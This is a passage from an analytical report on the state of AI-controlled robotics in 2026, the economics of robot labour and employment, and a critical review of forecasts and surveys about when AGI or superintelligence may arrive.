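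The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving. Those details matter because small error rates add up. If the 96% applies to each part and a car needs a set of 20 parts, only 44% of the sets would be complete and correct, compared with 98% if the success rate per part were 99.9%.

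The robot's speed in learning the job is more encouraging. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, saw a large improvement after a few weeks of additional training and little loss of performance on the real line. If robots could learn most factory jobs in a few weeks, companies could automate work that is too varied or too small in volume to justify a custom machine.

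Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. It closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, up from 0% for the earlier model, and took down a hanging mug and put it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The new model swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time, though the earlier one could not do it at all.

### Language models that control robots

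General language models not built for robotics can now control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

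The result shows that a model can adapt to unfamiliar scenes after very little practice. But in a simulation, parts don't wear out and falls do no damage. A factory also could not use a robot that fails 39% of the time.

Tests on real robots also show rapid gains from general models. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra picked out the right object with a two-armed robot in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. But on an easier test, where it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded only 25% of the time.

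General models are still weak at complex handling. In a simulated contest, four leading general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and spatial reasoning, but all four lost to a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it easily once told to hold the handles.

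Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests. Playground, a company that evaluates robots, found that the best system's odds of beating an older model rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising only 2.4-fold in the previous year. The odds are now 104 to 1, so the chance of winning has gone from about 92% to 99%, a much smaller change than the ninefold rise suggests.

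A more useful figure is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. It rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground attributes the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which is good evidence that progress in general AI is now helping robotics. But the acceleration may be a single jump from switching to general models, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

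### From demonstration to reliable work

Rivière and Denain reviewed what robots could do without human control in February 2026. Their findings predate that autumn's gains but show how much a commercial job requires.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking goods and unloading boxes in warehouses | Commercial use | Over 99% | Close to human or faster |
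| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the laboratory | About 95% | A quarter of human speed |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | Limited even in the laboratory | Often low or unclear | A third to a fifth of human speed |
| Connecting cables inside a computer | Limited even in the laboratory | Nobody had tried the full task | Unknown |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | Robots could do only parts of it | Unknown |

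Warehouse robots succeed because the work is simple and companies can design the building around them. Most other demonstrations used a robot trained for one task in one place. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be robots' failure to transfer skills to new objects and places. This failure matters less in a factory, where conditions are stable, than on a construction site, which changes every day. Robots may therefore learn to run chip factories well before they can build them.

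Some robots already do difficult factory work. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson set a series of household challenges for humanoids in September 2025, when he thought home robots were 15 years away, and that robots met them within months. But robots from the company Physical Intelligence, which attempted many of the challenges, had an average success rate of only about 52%, so robots may complete a task on video long before they can do it reliably.

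### What robot work costs

Unitree sells its child-sized G1 robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour that costs $30 an hour. The calculation assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and never needs help.

A robot that takes four times as long as a person and works 20 hours a day does five hours' worth of human work each day, worth $150. It pays for itself in 200 days, which is still an excellent investment. If it takes ten times as long as a person, it pays for itself in 500 days. But commercial machines can cost much more. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000.

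The AI that controls the robot can cost more than the worker. Toropov spent about $5 on each attempt with GPT-6 Astra, which would pay a worker for ten minutes at $30 an hour. Playground projects that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year, at about $12 each. At the same wage, $12 pays for 24 minutes of work, so the system would make sense for repairs but not for moving a bracket. This could change quickly if AI prices kept falling at their recent pace.

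### Factory jobs and wages

Studies of earlier robots give some idea of what happens to factory workers. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. It found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

In Germany, by contrast, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs fully made up for the factory jobs lost to robots. Many existing workers moved to new tasks in the same plant, so the loss of factory jobs mostly affected young people entering the labour market. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries for *Robots at Work* (2018) and found that robots had no significant effect on total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell.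 They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

Robots can therefore displace factory workers without causing anything like an industrial explosion. The studies are weak evidence about more capable robots, because displaced workers could move to tasks that the old robots could not do. A robot that learned new tasks as easily as people do could do those tasks too. Factories have so few AI-controlled robots so far that any effect on total factory employment is probably too small to detect.

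Job losses in offices and call centres are not evidence that AI is replacing industrial labour. A customer-service chatbot does not increase the supply of welders unless the people it replaces retrain. Office employment could fall without an industrial explosion, and Binder expects that such an explosion might even begin with more people working in factories, because investors would need them to build the first robots.

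### How far AI labour could remove the obstacles

The first robots would have to come from today's factories. Binder modelled this transition with a simplified version of the tables and found that the economy's total production would take several years to double. Investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, far above the industry's forecast for 2029. Unlike that forecast, the model assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work.

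Some tasks may remain hard to automate even then. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. With output doubling every year, that would take a little over four years. The argument works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but it is much weaker for the specialists who install and adjust chip-making machines, because they are few and take years to train.

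Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even if it became ten times as expensive, it would absorb only about a tenth of today's output. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would slow growth to a doubling time closer to two years. Supply could still be slow to expand, because a new mine can spend years waiting for permits.

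AI cannot make a government grant those permits. Binder expects regulation to delay but not stop an industrial explosion, because a state or country that allowed robots would grow much richer than its neighbours. This argument is persuasive for ordinary factories, which can move, but less so for advanced chips. The machines that print those chips come from very few suppliers, and the governments that control those suppliers could restrict the whole industry.

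Robots could also shorten construction by working at night. If a crew works 50 hours a week and robots can work 150, robots at human speed would finish in a third of the time. Robots that took four times as long on each task would need a third more time than the crew, unless the site had room for more of them. Concrete would still need time to harden, and engineers would still have to test each production line before relying on it.

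More AI labour would probably help most with robots' lack of skill. AIs could write better control software, design practice tasks and run millions of simulated attempts, and any improvement could reach existing robots as a software update. The need for real trials would still limit the pace, because a simulation can't reproduce every way a cable bends or a part sticks. More robots would allow more trials at once, so the number of robots and their skill could increase together. To show that this feedback was compounding, researchers would need to find that each generation of robots took less time than the last to build and equip its successor.

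## Forecasts from hardware trends and surveys of experts

Nobody has yet seen robots or AI systems that do research build several generations of successors, with each generation taking less time to build than the last, so every date for superintelligence is a forecast. The earliest forecasters did not account for this feedback. They estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extended the trend in hardware to the date when computers would match it.

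### Matching the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030.

Ten years later, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) raised the figure to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec started from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030.

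In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's figure as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, he assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He expected AI laboratories to get machines this powerful up to ten years after the first supercomputers reached that level.

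The inventor Ray Kurzweil did a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and arrived at 2 × 10¹⁶. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "Singularity" in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected machine | Outcome |
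|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 computer by 2030 | Met early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Home computer before 2030 | Met, counting 8-bit arithmetic |
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10¹⁴ | Best supercomputer, 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | Best supercomputer, 2015–2024 | Met by 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer, about 2020 | Not yet met |

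A $1,000 graphics card from 2025 does several hundred trillion 8-bit operations a second, about one-fortieth of Kurzweil's figure. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 cards will reach it in about nine years. These comparisons are rough, because an 8-bit operation does less than one of Moravec's instructions.

The forecasts did fairly well partly because, when computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the amount required changes the predicted date relatively little. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also includes comments by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10¹⁶, a hundred times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every year, that difference delays the date by less than seven years.

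Moravec also thought in 1998 that hardware progress was accelerating. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s, and he saw hints that the doubling time would shrink further. The acceleration did not last, and the performance per dollar of AI chips now doubles about every 20 months.

### Hardware without the algorithm

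By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom added a note to his paper that month saying that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The lasting objection to hardware forecasts is that a computer as powerful as a brain is of little use until somebody knows what program to run on it.

Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so AI had to wait until that much computing power was cheap. He also attributed AI's slow start to limited hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers' budgets shrank and their programs kept running at about a million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's brain.

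Hanson doubted that this explained the slow progress. Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they believed computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster computers might not help. Hanson also pointed out that if computing power per researcher set the pace, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

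Moravec considered the proposal to fund fewer researchers and more hardware. In his example, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in year 20. If a funder kept only ten of them and spent the savings on hardware, the ten would have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec thought they could not do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how researchers and computing power together produce successful trials. Economists are still trying to estimate that formula, and they know least about the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

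Later events mostly support the view that researchers find algorithms through access to cheap computing. Bostrom expected neuroscience to reveal the brain's learning rules by about 2012. He thought backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network by tracing its errors backwards through the connections, worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Companies now use it to train their largest models. The main changes were increases in computing and data, along with designs such as the transformer, whose advantage would have been hard to see on the computers of 1998.

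However, the reply does not give a date. ChatGPT appeared 17 years after Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate, and even then it could not do most of what people do. Hardware with the estimated computing power of a brain was a useful sign that AI might soon become possible, but people could not use it to predict whether AI was two or twenty years away.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for what is now Coefficient Giving, tried to include the compute needed to find the program. It estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution.

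Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. The anchors in between were estimates of the computation needed to train neural networks that do about as much computation per second as a brain, with the amount of training inferred from scaling laws. She combined the anchors with trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

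The lowest anchor, the lifetime figure, was too low. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times that figure, and was not transformative in her sense. Her assumption about algorithms, by contrast, was too cautious. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two or three years, a five- to elevenfold reduction over seven years. The actual reduction for GPT-2 was 700-fold, so her assumption was clearly too cautious even allowing for that model's small size. The 2020 model also extended past trends in algorithms without accounting for AI speeding them up.

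### AI 2027 and its revisions

More recent forecasts centre on that feedback. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their own forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026.

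The latest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI is multiplying the company's pace of progress by about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

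*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that they also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli thinks this outcome is unlikely. The forecast assumes that once AI research is automated, more AI research is enough to reach expert ability in every field. People who expect a slower transition usually doubt this, because AI may need data from other fields that it cannot produce for itself. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that extra compute for experiments caused some of Anthropic's acceleration.

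The evidence so far supports his first objection. METR's result makes early automation of AI research more likely, but it is not direct evidence about law, medicine or chip manufacturing. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence.

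### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra drew a more dramatic conclusion from the same assessment. If AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, they do about ten days' work in a day, and the speedup should grow as the models improve. Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation depends on how often the pace of progress doubles. At a steady twice the old pace, a year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace starts there and doubles every six months, the year brings about 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, about 11. One measured doubling is not enough to establish how quickly others would follow, so it is fair to call the extrapolation naive. It does show how little time there might be to react if the pace keeps doubling.

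Cotra's recent errors have been underestimates. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, though with a wide 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

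### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline for superintelligence in autumn 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible.

Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask profound new questions, but the OpenAI system solved the prize problem without that ability.

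He thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be more valuable to them than a hundred settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them. A system that tries huge numbers of ideas and combines results from neighbouring fields could therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks the ideas needed for the transformer were available two years before anyone put them together.

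The comparison depends on AI research giving feedback as quickly and reliably as mathematics does. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a full-scale test of a training method takes months and a large share of a company's chips. Patel's argument is therefore strong for improvements that researchers can test quickly on a few chips, and weaker for those that need a full-scale test.

He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The share rose rapidly, but it can rise at most fourfold from here, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

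In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models' weak ability to learn still limits their productivity, and that it is wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He expects automated AI research to remove such weaknesses, so his forecast date, like that of the AI 2027 team, requires progress in AI research to carry over to every other field.

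Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts that AI progress will lead to general superintelligence. He expects that within a few years AI will surpass people at the engineering needed to run many GPUs together, and that this will make experiments much easier. But he doesn't think it will make the models dramatically different in nature.

Informed people can disagree less than their headline dates suggest. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought even the lower probability called for serious planning.

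### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most detailed recent survey of experts, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The respondents were AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records of prediction).

The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial AI system that can outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave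 a 25% chance that the date would be 2039 or earlier.

The 2050 date is conditional, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. An expert who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The experts also had to predict what a panel will agree on, which adds a second source of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on an earlier wave after readers found an error involving this kind of question.

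Anthropic asked its staff and US adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it for them (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

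In August, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains that the public could answer "don't know" and that the researchers excluded the 12–21% who did so on each question. Staff did not have that option but could skip questions.

The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model, which implied median US economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in a little over four years, which is very fast but much slower than the yearly doubling in Binder's model of an industrial explosion.

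Neither survey asked directly about an intelligence explosion. The closest was an August 2025 pilot in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about the acceleration of AI progress and its effects on society (METR, 2025). Eighteen people are too few to represent a field, and they answered more than a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

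In 2023, AI Impacts asked about the automation of all labour in a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. Doing every task ought to include doing every job, so the 69-year gap shows how strongly wording can affect the answers.

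### Why the forecasts differ

| Who | When, in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May | AGI, as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May | AGI, as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| US adults | August | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% by 2030 |
| Anthropic staff | August | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% by 2030 |
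| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Patel | November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | 2040 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. The staff's 91% forecast does not contradict the experts' forecast of 2050, because AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 and still take decades to beat professionals in every office job at a reasonable price. Similarly, there could be a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but no full automation until 2040 if other fields turn out to be harder.

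Timing explains part of the remaining difference. The expert panel answered before that autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment, and AI progress had begun to outpace its short-term forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. A panel surveyed today might well give an earlier date for AGI, though nobody knows how much earlier.

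Anthropic's staff and the public both answered in August, so timing cannot explain the gap between them. The two groups also largely agreed about what AI could already do. Sacher and colleagues put more weight on experience with AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the public. Staff can also see unreleased models. But their work is unusually well suited to AI, so they may generalise too readily from programming to other jobs. Lambert offers a similar explanation for the high expectations he hears from industry researchers.

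People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and employees who own shares gain if investors share that expectation. Selection and incentives therefore both favor high expectations among employees, and the survey can't separate their effects from those of better information. Asking new employees the same questions when they join and again a year later would help, because a large change would point to experience rather than selection.

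The forecasts of November 2026 are less independent than they appear because they rely heavily on METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic. Lifland's group and Cotra both start from that estimate, and Patel cites it as his first piece of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many others who reconsidered their dates in response to it. If the estimate was too high, most of these forecasts would move to later dates.
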